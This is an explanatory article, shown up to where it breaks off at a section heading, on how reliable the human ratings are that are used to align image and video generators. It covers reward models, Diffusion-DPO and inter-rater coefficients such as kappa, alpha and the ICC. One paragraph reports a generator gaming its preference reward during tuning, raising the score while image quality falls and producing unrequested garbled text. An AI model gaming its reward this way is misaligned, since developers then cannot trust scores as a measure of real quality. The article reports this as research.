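# Reliability of human judgments used to align image and video generating models

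## How human judgments of images and videos become a training signal

Image and video generators produce a picture or a clip from a written description, called a prompt. Many are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture is left. They learn from very large collections of captioned images, but those collections are a poor guide to what people want from a prompt. A model trained on them alone may leave out a requested object, draw a hand with six fingers or compose a scene that nobody likes. Developers therefore train the generator further, in a stage often called post-training or alignment, to produce outputs that people prefer.

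Evidence about what people prefer comes from raters' judgments of generated outputs. Two raters who see the same two pictures often choose differently, and one rater may choose differently on another day. Reliability is the degree to which judgments would stay the same with other raters or on another occasion. It matters for training the generator because a careless choice is given the same label as a considered one.

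### From a click to a tuned generator

The web application in *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) shows the process in its simplest form. A user types a prompt, receives two images, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The application then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user compares again, until they change the prompt. Each round records the prompt, the two images, and a label that is 1 for the chosen image and 0 for the other, or 0.5 for each in a tie. A choice between two outputs from the same prompt is called a pairwise preference. Unless the user declares a tie, the label doesn't record how close the choice was.

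Developers can use the label to train a reward model, a second model that learns to score outputs in the raters' place, or they can apply it to the generator directly. Reward models commonly rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If image a has the score r_a and image b the score r_b, the predicted probability that a rater prefers a is

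P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the choices people actually made become probable. For a winner w and a loser l, the loss (the quantity that training drives down) is

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l).

Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that, under this loss, each training step on a label widens the gap between winner and loser in proportion to 1 − σ(r_w − r_l), the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. A label therefore changes the model little when it matches a confident prediction and a lot when it contradicts one, even if the rater simply clicked on the wrong image.

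The same loss accepts fractional labels. If five raters judge a pair and split 4–1, the label can be 0.8, and the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is also 0.8, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4 points. With a single vote, the label is 1, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

Once the reward model is ready, it replaces the human raters. The generator produces images from prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring images more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

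Diffusion-DPO does without the reward model and tunes the generator on the preferred and rejected images themselves. Its loss is

loss = −E[ log σ( β T (g_t(w) − g_t(l)) ) ], where g_t(x) = log π_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) − log π_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t, c).

Here c is the prompt, t is one of the T denoising steps, π_θ is the generator in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of it made before this training. The term g_t(x) measures how much more probable the generator makes a denoising step towards image x than the frozen copy does. The expression is the Bradley–Terry loss with g_t in place of the reward, and β sets how closely the generator is held to the copy. Computing the probability of a finished image takes too much computation, so the method picks one random step for each pair and multiplies by T to represent all the steps. Lai and colleagues show that this gives an upper bound on the loss one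 would ideally minimise. In practice, the procedure adds noise to both images and has the generator predict that noise. The loss falls when the generator's error on the winner shrinks relative to the copy's, and when its error on the loser grows. A rater's label for two finished pictures is therefore applied to every denoising step, including those at which hardly anything is visible. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes later variants that give separate steps their own preferences instead.

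### Ratings, rankings, defect flags and video

Annotators can also judge outputs in ways other than choosing between two. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected three kinds of judgment from trained annotators. The annotators first rated each image on seven-point scales for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its overall quality. They then ticked boxes for defects such as distorted bodies, blur or violent content. Finally, they ranked the four to nine images generated from each prompt by dragging them into five slots, each of which held at most two images.

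Rankings are efficient, since putting nine images in strict order yields 36 pairs. But the pairs are not independent, because an annotator who badly misplaces one image can get up to eight of them wrong.

Of the judgments annotators make, defect flags are the closest to factual. Xu and colleagues' annotators flagged body problems in about 21% of images, averaged over prompt categories, and repeated objects in about 3%. Developers can use these flags to find out what is wrong with an image, whereas a comparison shows only that annotators preferred another one.

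Researchers can also convert ratings on a scale into pairwise preferences. In *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected scores from 1 to 5 on aesthetics, detail, match with the prompt and overall quality. They reduced the two scores in each pair of images to a win, a loss or a tie, and averaged the results over three annotators.

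Sources differ on whether comparisons or absolute scores are better. According to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), human judgments of images are often more reliable as comparisons. Alibaba's Qwen team used both, and its *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) argues for absolute scores because they record how good an image is, not just which of two is better. The two positions are compatible, since a score carries more information than a choice but also leaves more room for raters to use the scale differently, with one giving a 4 where another gives a 3.

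Video adds time, motion and physical behaviour to the comparison. Raters judge still images quickly. In two sample tasks in the supplement to *HPSv3*, a reward model for images, they took 9.6 and 5.7 seconds on average, and the fastest answer came in under one second. Two five-second clips, played one after the other, take at least ten seconds to watch. Videos can also have faults that still images cannot, such as a face that changes between frames, a stuttering walk or a glass that tips over without spilling. Raters have to weigh a brief fault against a sharper picture throughout, and remember the first clip while watching the second. Physical plausibility, whether things move and collide as they would in reality, is more a matter of fact than of taste, but a simple pairwise choice does not record it separately from overall preference.

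Separate scores avoid some of this. *Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance's report on its video model, scores how well a clip follows the task separately from how closely it matches reference material, such as a supplied subject or motion. On one kind of task with a reference video, OpenAI's Sora 2 averaged 3.00 for task following, compared with 2.91 for Kling 3 Omni and 2.89 for Seedance 2.0. These margins are so small that the ranking depends heavily on how consistent the scoring is.

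### How many people judged each pair

Much published research on tuning image generators uses a handful of public datasets, including Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) added HPDv2, the work of 57 contractors (50 labelers and 7 checkers). *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced HPDv3, which admitted only annotators who gave the accepted answer on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Those pairs came from a set that 20 professional artists had judged.

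| Dataset | Who judged, and how | People per training pair | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | Users of a web application, choosing between two images from their own prompt, ties allowed | 1 | Kirstain and colleagues |
| ImageReward | Trained annotators, ranking 4 to 9 images | Apparently 1, plus an inspector's check | Xu and colleagues |
| HPDv2 | Contractors, ranking 4 images | 1 (10 in the test set) | Wu and colleagues |
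| HPDv3 | Screened annotators, choosing between two images; Midjourney users, picking from four | 9 to 19; 1 for Midjourney images | Ma and colleagues |

The entry for ImageReward is an inference from the published counts. The dataset has 136,892 pairs over 8,878 prompts, or about 15 per prompt, the number of pairs produced when one person ranks six images. For HPDv2, the arithmetic is exact. With one annotator per group, 107,515 groups of four images give six pairs each, or 645,090 comparisons.

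A pair judged once by one person can't show disagreement, so for most of these training labels nobody can find out later which were close calls. HPDv3 is only a partial exception, for two reasons. First, its annotated pairs were used to train the reward model, HPSv3, only if confidence in the label reached 95%, which excluded the contested pairs (a later section discusses the effects of such filtering). Second, the training data also included older comparisons. Of the 1.52 million training pairs, 652,000 came from the new comparisons and 870,000 from Pick-a-Pic, HPDv2, ImageReward and Midjourney users, so about 57% of the pairs apparently had a single judge.

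### What still rests on human labels in late 2026

The older datasets remain in use. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which proposes a new tuning method, trains on the first version of Pick-a-Pic, and *FestDPO* (2026) uses the second, which has 851,293 pairs. Other work uses human labels indirectly, through a reward model. *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tunes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with HPSv3 as the reward, so its training signal derives from the human ratings used to train HPSv3. Human labels also underlie part of its evaluation. The tuned model's score on ImageReward, which was itself trained on human preferences, rises from −0.54 to −0.18.

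The Qwen developers' own report of June 2026 describes training reward models on human pairwise choices and five-point scores. The largest collection of such judgments belongs to Arena, a company whose public leaderboard ranks models by users' blind votes. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on about 5 million of those votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 models. The researchers used it to tune two strong generators. FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points on Arena's leaderboard and Ideogram-4 gained 20, with an uncertainty of 13 points either way on each tuned model's score.

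When Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2-dev on the preference reward alone, the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. To fix this, they added rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no questions that a vision-language model answers about each image, such as whether every requested object is present. They also added detectors for known reward exploits, such as unrequested garbled text. If a detector finds one, the image loses whatever it gained from the preference reward.

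Some teams replace the human labels. *Lens* (2026) describes a generator whose post-training uses rubrics as explicit criteria. *PosterReward* (2026), on graphic design, collects preference data from AI judges, citing the time and labour that human annotation takes. Human choices are no longer the only training signal, but the Qwen and Arena work still relies heavily on them.

### What medical reader studies offer

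Measuring how reliable such labels are requires several people to label the same items. Medicine has done this for decades in reader studies, in which several clinicians, known as readers, independently interpret the same set of medical images. Suppose ten radiologists each read the same 200 mammograms and rate every one from 1 (surely normal) to 5 (surely cancer). The investigators use biopsies and later follow-up to establish which women had cancer. They treat this answer, called the reference standard, as correct and calculate each reader's accuracy against it. They also compare the readers with one another to measure how far they agree. The statistics account for chance in the selection of both readers and images, since ten other radiologists or 200 other mammograms would have produced somewhat different results.

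Rating generated images is like diagnosing patients in that several people each judge many items. Most of the same methods therefore apply, including the agreement coefficients described in the next section, the analysis of how strict or lenient each judge is, and the rules for settling a split panel. An investigator can check whether a hand has five fingers by counting them, but no equivalent of a biopsy can confirm which picture someone prefers. A rater whose preference differs from the rest of the panel's may have made a mistake or may just like different pictures.

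### Raters who agree and are wrong

Agreement among raters is evidence of reliability, which is different from validity, the degree to which judgments measure what they are meant to measure. In one sample task from the *HPSv3* supplement, raters agreed on a wrong answer. They compared a real photograph with an image from Stable Diffusion 3, and the supplement reports that all 19 took the photograph for the synthetic image (the percentage beside the count, 94.7, would fit 18 of 19). Another 19 raters would very probably have made the same mistake. The pair's confidence score was 0.95, high enough for the training set, so a filter based only on agreement would keep the pair.

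The written guideline for HPDv3 told annotators to choose the picture they preferred and didn't mention which one was real. If the 19 annotators in this example were answering that question, they liked the generated picture better and the label is correct. Their votes would be errors if the question were which picture was real.

Developers tell their raters to prioritize different qualities. Xu and colleagues tell annotators in their manual that for most tasks fidelity and harmlessness outweigh the match with the prompt. The Qwen team puts the match with the prompt first, followed by structural distortion, texture and aesthetic appeal. The HPDv3 guideline warns against considering only the match between text and image. Raters from the three projects could therefore disagree about whether a beautiful picture that lacks one requested object is better than a plain one that includes it, even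 if all the raters within each project agreed.

Kirstain and colleagues make the stronger claim that outside raters are the wrong people to ask. People who write prompts often have a fuller idea in mind than their words convey, and an annotator who sees only the words can't judge the image against that idea. Wu and colleagues object that anonymous internet users are hard to check, and they found that 34.9% of Pick-a-Pic's examples use prompts that recur more than 50 times. Both points seem right. The person who wrote a prompt is probably the most valid judge of whether an image fits the idea behind the prompt, but no second rater shares that idea, so only the same user on another day could repeat the judgment.

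## Measuring agreement between raters with kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation

The simplest measure of reliability is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same answer. This percentage is hard to interpret because raters who pay no attention also agree some of the time. Two raters who click at random between two pictures choose the same one half the time, and two who almost never tick a box agree on nearly every image. Statisticians have developed several coefficients to account for chance agreement, and researchers now report them for generated images and videos. The coefficients define chance differently and differ in how they score answers that are close but not identical, so two of them can give very different figures for the same data.

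### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, applies to two raters who sort items into categories. The observed agreement, p_o, is the share of items on which they give the same answer. The chance agreement, p_e, is the share on which they would match if each kept their usual mix of answers but answered independently of the other. If one rater answers "yes" on a share p_1 of the items and the other on a share p_2, then

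p_e = p_1 p_2 + (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2), and κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa's numerator is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, and its denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

In a pairwise task the researcher can randomise which image appears on the left. Each rater then picks the left image about half the time, so p_e = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If two raters agree on 62.4% of pairs,

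κ = (0.624 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.248.

They have covered about a quarter of the distance from coin-tossing to full agreement. An agreement of 75% would give a kappa of 0.50, and 90% would give 0.80. (A later section converts such figures into a rater error rate.)

Kappa also depends on which images are compared. In HPDv2, Wu and colleagues found that agreement on comparisons with Stable Diffusion 1.4 ranged from 62.1% to 92.2%, depending on where the other image came from. If chance agreement is 50%, these figures correspond to kappas of 0.24 and 0.84. Raters agree more when one image is plainly better, so a low kappa may mean that the raters were careless or that the images were similar in quality.

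Chance agreement is 0.5 only if the two labels are arbitrary, as "left" and "right" are after randomisation. An analyst could also label each choice by the generator that made the chosen image. If both raters choose the stronger generator's image 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An observed agreement of 84% then gives a kappa of 0.50, compared with 0.68 under the arbitrary labels. Both calculations are valid. With arbitrary labels, kappa measures agreement beyond random clicking, while with generator labels it measures agreement beyond the raters' shared preference for one generator.

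### Larger panels, ties and rating scales

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to panels of more than two. For each item it takes all possible pairs of raters and finds the share that agree. When five raters split 4–1, six of the ten pairs agree, which gives 0.6, and a 3–2 split gives 0.4. If n raters judge each item and n_ij of them choose category j for item i, then

P_i = Σ_j n_ij (n_ij − 1) / (n(n − 1)), and κ = (P̄ − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

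P̄ is the average of P_i over the items. P_e is the sum of the squared shares of each category among all the answers.

Panels also make it easy to choose a flattering percentage. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) reports 480 judgments, three for each of 160 image pairs. The annotators reached a majority on 98.8% of the pairs and were unanimous on 73.8%, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.690. The 98.8% is almost no evidence of agreement, because three people choosing between two images always produce a majority, and these annotators could miss one only because they were also allowed to choose a tie. Unanimity is more informative, though three people choosing at random between two images would still be unanimous a quarter of the time. The published counts imply that two randomly chosen annotators agreed on about 82% of the pairs, and this is the percentage that kappa corrects for chance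 agreement.

Counting ties as a third answer can lower kappa a good deal. For *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared the same 400 pairs of images. When two annotators both chose an image rather than a tie, they agreed 83.8% of the time, which would be a kappa of about 0.68 if chance agreement were 0.5. With ties included, Fleiss' kappa was 0.49. Leaving out ties removes many of the pairs that people found hard to separate. Part of the gap may also come from the chance term, because all three annotators favoured the same model overall.

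Neither Cohen's original kappa nor Fleiss' version gives partial credit. If one rater declares a tie and the other prefers image A, the formula counts this as a full disagreement, the same as if they had chosen opposite images. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, proposed a remedy, in which each kind of disagreement carries a penalty:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance).

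Under the common quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the answers. On a five-point scale, a one-step difference receives 1/16 of the maximum penalty and a two-step difference receives 1/4.

The choice of weights can change kappa substantially. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of images, and each chooses A 40 times, B 40 times and a tie 20 times. They agree on 70 pairs, only one of them declares a tie on 24, and they choose opposite images on 6. Unweighted kappa is (0.70 − 0.36) / 0.64 = 0.53. With quadratic weights, the penalty when only one rater declares a tie is a quarter of the penalty for opposite choices. The average observed penalty is then 0.12, the penalty expected by chance is 0.40, and kappa is 1 − 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.70.

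*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) uses kappa with quadratic weights. Six annotators judged which of two images better matched a description, with ties allowed. Kappa averaged 0.681 across pairs of annotators but ranged from 0.405 to 0.874. An average over a panel can therefore hide one member who judges quite differently from the others.

Researchers can apply the same coefficient to one rater on two occasions. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), an annotator rescored a subset of images after six months, and the quadratic weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54. Most changes were a single step, which the researchers attribute to the annotator becoming more critical. Quadratic weights penalise single steps lightly, so a value as low as 0.54 suggests that the scores covered only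 a narrow part of the scale.

Krippendorff's alpha is the most general of these coefficients. It has the form

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole dataset regardless of item. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement. For unordered categories it is 0 or 1, and for numerical scores it is usually the squared difference. Alpha accepts any number of raters and tolerates missing ratings, which suits large projects where each rater sees only some of the images.

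A published alpha is hard to interpret unless the researchers state how they measured disagreement. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) reports that two annotators agreed on 247 of 350 image pairs (70.6%), with an alpha of 0.60. With three possible answers and no partial credit, chance agreement is at least one third, so alpha could not have exceeded about 0.56. The researchers must have given partial credit, perhaps for ties, or offered more than three answers.

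In *Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction*, Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to score images from 1 to 4 for a particular use. Alpha between each annotator's scores and the mean of the others' scores was 0.347 for phone backgrounds, 0.436 for presentations and 0.447 for T-shirts. This method usually gives a higher figure than comparing two individuals, because a mean contains less noise than one person's scores.

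### Rare defects and the prevalence paradox

Chance agreement is very high when one answer is rare. Suppose two raters check 1,000 images for a defect such as a duplicated limb. Each flags 5% of the images, and they agree on 92%.

| | Rater 2 flags | Rater 2 does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 flags | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Rater 1 does not flag | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

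Two raters who each flagged 5% of the images at random would already agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of them. Kappa is therefore

κ = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16.

Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the prevalence paradox, or the kappa paradox. "Prevalence" here means how often raters give an answer, which may differ from how often that answer is correct. For example, in *Non-contrast CT synthesis using patch-based cycle-consistent generative adversarial network* (Kalantar, Hindocha and colleagues, 2023), three experienced doctors tried to tell 100 synthetic CT slices from 100 real ones. Half the slices were real, but the published accuracy figures imply that the doctors answered "real" about 76% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.06, which corresponds to a raw agreement of about 66%. If the doctors had used the two answers equally often, the same raw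 agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.3.

Many statisticians regard the paradox as a fault in kappa and have proposed replacements. Some versions fix chance at one divided by the number of categories, whatever the raters' habits, which gives 0.84 for the duplicated limbs. The best-known alternative is AC1, from the statistician Kilem Gwet. It keeps kappa's form but replaces the chance term:

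AC1 = (p_o − γ) / (1 − γ), with γ = 2π(1 − π),

where π is the average share of items that the two raters flag. The reasoning behind γ is that raters guess only on some items, by tossing a fair coin, and are certain about the rest. Gwet estimates the share of items with guessing as 4π(1 − π), which is largest when the two answers are equally common. A guess produces agreement half the time, hence 2π(1 − π). As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out, this chance term cannot exceed 0.5, however rare the defect. For the duplicated limbs it is 0.095, and AC1 is 0.91.

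Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), is the probability that two independent raters with the same flagging rate *disagree*. AC1 therefore rises as an answer becomes rarer, even though chance agreement becomes more likely. In one of their examples, two raters each say "yes" to 90% of items and agree as seldom as those totals allow, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. In the duplicated-limbs example, raters who flagged 5% of the images at random would score an AC1 of 0.895, close to the 0.91 of the two raters in the table.

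For rare defects, kappa's low value fairly reflects how little the two raters' flags overlap. When one rater flags an image, the other flags it too only 20% of the time, so a detector trained on one rater's flags would learn to find defects that the other mostly doesn't see. The 92% agreement comes almost entirely from images that neither rater flagged.

Kappa's critics are right, however, that it can't rank raters or tasks when prevalence differs. Imagine two raters who each catch 80% of real defects and wrongly flag 5% of clean images, with independent mistakes. If half the images are defective, their kappa is 0.58. If only 5% are defective, it falls to 0.33, though the raters are just as good. In ImageReward, annotators flagged body problems about seven times as often as repeated objects, so a lower kappa for repeated objects would not show that people judge them less carefully. Kappa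 is more informative when reported with the percentage agreement on flagged images (20% in the table) and on unflagged images (96%).

### The intraclass correlation for scores

When raters give numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It splits the variation in the scores into three parts: real differences between items (V_item), differences between lenient and strict raters (V_rater), and everything left over (V_rest), such as momentary lapses and individual reactions to particular items. For a single rater,

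ICC (absolute agreement) = V_item / (V_item + V_rater + V_rest)

ICC (consistency) = V_item / (V_item + V_rest).

The consistency version of the intraclass correlation ignores a constant difference in strictness. If one rater gives three videos 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, consistency is 1.00, but absolute agreement is only 0.67. Such differences are common. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgments, the annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Consistency is enough if one rater scores both images in a pair and the developers use only the difference, because that rater's strictness cancels out. If different people score the two images, their strictness affects the result, so absolute agreement is the right measure. Neither version removes differences in how often raters use the extreme scores, because these are not constant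 shifts. In the same study, the share of images that an annotator scored 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%.

Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, list three further choices a researcher must make when calculating an ICC: whether the same raters score every item, whether the raters represent a wider population, and whether the ICC should describe one rater or the mean of several. They warn that an ICC published without these choices is impossible to understand.

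The ICC also depends on how much the items differ, as does alpha. If V_item is 4 and the other two parts add up to 1, the ICC is 0.80. If the same raters score a more uniform set with a V_item of 1, the ICC drops to 0.50, although their errors have not changed. A test set that mixes output from crude early generators and excellent recent ones will therefore produce a higher ICC than a set from a single strong generator, although the second kind is often what developers need to judge during tuning.

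The table lists the data each coefficient suits, largely following Geijer and colleagues, and the main weakness of each.

| Coefficient | Suitable data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, unordered categories | Falls when one answer is rare |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered answers | Depends on the chosen weights |
| Fleiss' kappa | Equal number of raters per item, unordered categories | No partial credit, no missing ratings |
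| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, any scale, missing ratings | Mixes strictness with random error |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more raters, unordered categories | Can be high without any real association |
| Single-rater ICC | Scores from one person per item | Depends on the spread of the items |
| Averaged ICC | Means of several people's scores | Higher than the reliability of one person's scores |

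### A moderate and a high figure from the same data

Averaging several raters' scores leaves the differences between items intact and shrinks the noise. If one rater's scores have reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k raters:

r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r).

Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Question Scene Graph*, report both kinds of figure for FinePhyEval, a dataset of human scores for videos from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Wan 2.1. In a pilot, students scored 50 videos from 1 to 5 on four criteria, with three scores per video on each. The average alpha was 0.592, and the average ICC for a mean of three raters was 0.840. The Spearman–Brown formula accounts for most of the gap:

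r_3 = (3 × 0.592) / (1 + 2 × 0.592) = 0.81.

This calculation, which is not in the paper, assumes that alpha can be treated as the reliability of a single rater. That is reasonable because, as Geijer and colleagues note, alpha and the ICC coincide for two raters with numerical scores. The two coefficients can differ in other designs, and the fit varies between criteria.

| Criterion | Published alpha | Mean of three, calculated from alpha | Published ICC for a mean of three |
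|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.588 | 0.81 | 0.889 |
| Actions | 0.635 | 0.84 | 0.875 |
| Physics | 0.543 | 0.78 | 0.773 |
| Overall judgment | 0.603 | 0.82 | 0.821 |
| Average | 0.592 | 0.81 | 0.840 |

Both figures can be correct, since the lower one applies to a single student's score and the higher one to the mean of three students' scores. Pothiraj and colleagues rely on the 0.840 when they conclude that the annotations are reliable. But the full dataset has 780 scores, four for each of 195 videos, which implies that most videos have only one score per criterion. For those videos, the relevant reliability is about 0.6.

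The description of the pilot is also inconsistent, because six students who each rated 8 or 9 videos would have produced at most 54 sets of scores, but three sets for each of 50 videos makes 150. The type of ICC that Pothiraj and colleagues report assumes that the same raters scored every video, which can't have been the case with six students and three scores per video.

By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging the scores of seven raters would be enough to raise reliability from 0.592 for a single rater to 0.9. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If every rater overlooks the same flaw in a video, their mean score won't reflect it either. Averaging also cancels differences of taste along with mistakes, so the mean can be reliable even when individual raters like quite different things.

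Similar reasoning applies to categorical judgments, because kappa is closely related to the ICC. *Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables* (1993) shows that Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi, the two-rater form of Fleiss' kappa, can both be interpreted as intraclass correlations under different statistical models. A panel's average can therefore be fairly stable even when kappa between individual raters is low.

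### Why "moderate" and "substantial" are conventions

Many papers describe a coefficient with a word, usually from a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. On that scale, 0.00 to 0.20 is "slight" agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and 0.81 to 1.00 "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their divisions as arbitrary but offered them as a useful guideline. No experiment established that agreement becomes adequate at 0.61.

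Other scales label the same values differently. Pothiraj and colleagues call their alpha of 0.592 "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale and their ICC of 0.840 "excellent" on a scale by the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti, where "excellent" starts at 0.75. *Autoregressive Mosaics* also describes its alpha of 0.60 as moderate, but adds that it falls below 0.667, the usual minimum for drawing tentative conclusions from alpha. The weighted and unweighted kappas for the 100 pairs with ties, 0.70 and 0.53, would count as "substantial" and "moderate", although both were calculated from the same answers.

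These verbal labels fit AC1 even less well, because AC1 is usually higher than kappa. Vach and Gerke trace the habit of applying them to AC1 to *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, a 2013 study of psychiatric diagnoses by Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, including Gwet. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a reader study of infected joint implants, counts 0.80 or more as excellent for both kappa and AC1. By that standard, two people who each flagged a random 5% of images would have excellent agreement on AC1.

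The textbook chapter *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* takes the more useful view that what counts as good agreement depends on what the judgments are for. The 400 comparisons in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* had a kappa of only 0.49, but each annotator separately favoured the same model on every set of prompts. This is good evidence of which model people prefer on average, because individual disagreements largely cancel out over many pairs. The same kappa would be a much bigger problem if a developer used one annotator's choice on each pair as a training label.

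### Confidence intervals and small trials

A kappa from a sample of items is an estimate, and another sample would give a different value. In a pairwise task with chance fixed at 0.5, kappa equals 2p_o − 1, so the uncertainty is simply twice that of the percentage. For n independent pairs, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

κ ± 1.96 × 2 √(p_o (1 − p_o) / n).

If two raters agree on 19 of 30 pairs, kappa is 0.27, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.61. On the Landis and Koch scale, that range runs from "poor" (below zero) to "substantial". With 62.4% agreement, the interval is 0.15 to 0.34 for 400 pairs and 0.19 to 0.31 for 1,000.

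For rare defects the formula is more complicated, because the chance term is also estimated. For the two raters who checked for duplicated limbs, the standard large-sample version gives a confidence interval for kappa of about 0.05 to 0.27, even with 1,000 images. A sample of 30 images would be almost useless, because a rater who flags 5% of images has about a one in five chance of flagging none of the 30, and kappa is undefined if neither rater flags any.

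In *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, Gwet shows that the variance formula for Fleiss' kappa in widely used statistical software is invalid for confidence intervals. The formula assumes that the raters agree only by chance, so it works for testing that assumption but not for estimating the precision of a kappa well above zero. Geijer and colleagues recommend the bootstrap instead. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the rated items, allowing repeats, recalculates the coefficient, and does this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If several images share a prompt, the analyst should draw whole prompts, since judgments of related images are not independent. The interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of items. It is too narrow for conclusions about raters in general, because other raters might have agreed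 more or less.

Medical researchers often calculate in advance how many cases they need. The implant study needed 59 to test its kappa against 0.50 with 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the improvement it was designed to find. Using simulations, Cicchetti and Fleiss found in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa* that a valid test of weighted kappa needs at least 20 to 100 cases, depending on the number of points on the scale. A precise estimate can take many more.

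Video projects have sometimes relied on little evidence of agreement. In *VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), 15 annotators scored videos from 1 to 5 after training that included practice rounds of 30 to 50 videos with feedback from reviewers. *VideoScore2* reports agreement from two trials of 30 videos each, without confidence intervals. Alpha was 0.92 and 0.91 for visual quality, 0.83 and 0.78 for the match with the prompt, and 0.83 and 0.81 for physical consistency. If two people rated each video, an alpha of 0.78 from 30 videos would have a confidence interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.89. More raters would narrow it somewhat.

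He and colleagues also report how often all the annotators' scores for a video fell within one point of each other. When annotators rated how well videos matched their prompts, this happened for 93% of videos in one trial and 80% in the other, a difference of four videos. The 80% figure has an interval of about 63% to 90%. The measure is also lenient, since two people choosing scores at random on a five-point scale would be within one point of each other 52% of the time.

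Even a precise figure from such a trial might not describe the finished dataset of 27,168 videos. Annotators may be more careful in a trial than after several hundred videos. The dataset also mixes output from more than twenty generators, from crude early models to recent commercial ones, and a wide spread of quality raises alpha. This may partly explain why alpha for physical consistency was above 0.8 here but only 0.543 in FinePhyEval, whose three generators were all recent. A better check would have several annotators independently score a random sample of the production videos, without knowing which videos were in the sample.

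## How far raters agree about generated images and videos

Researchers used to publish almost nothing about whether their raters agreed. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers on image generators, most of them from computer vision conferences between 2017 and 2022. Only 20 included a human evaluation. None of those 20 reported agreement, and only four gave the number of ratings per image. *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 89 papers on video generators published since 2016 and found that 44 relied entirely on automatic metrics. Of the other 45, only two used agreement to check the quality of their annotations.

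There appears to be no newer count. Many papers from 2026 report a figure for agreement, but it is unclear what share of the field they represent. The published figures may also overstate how far raters usually agree, because a team whose raters disagreed badly has a reason to leave the number out.

### Agreement across tasks

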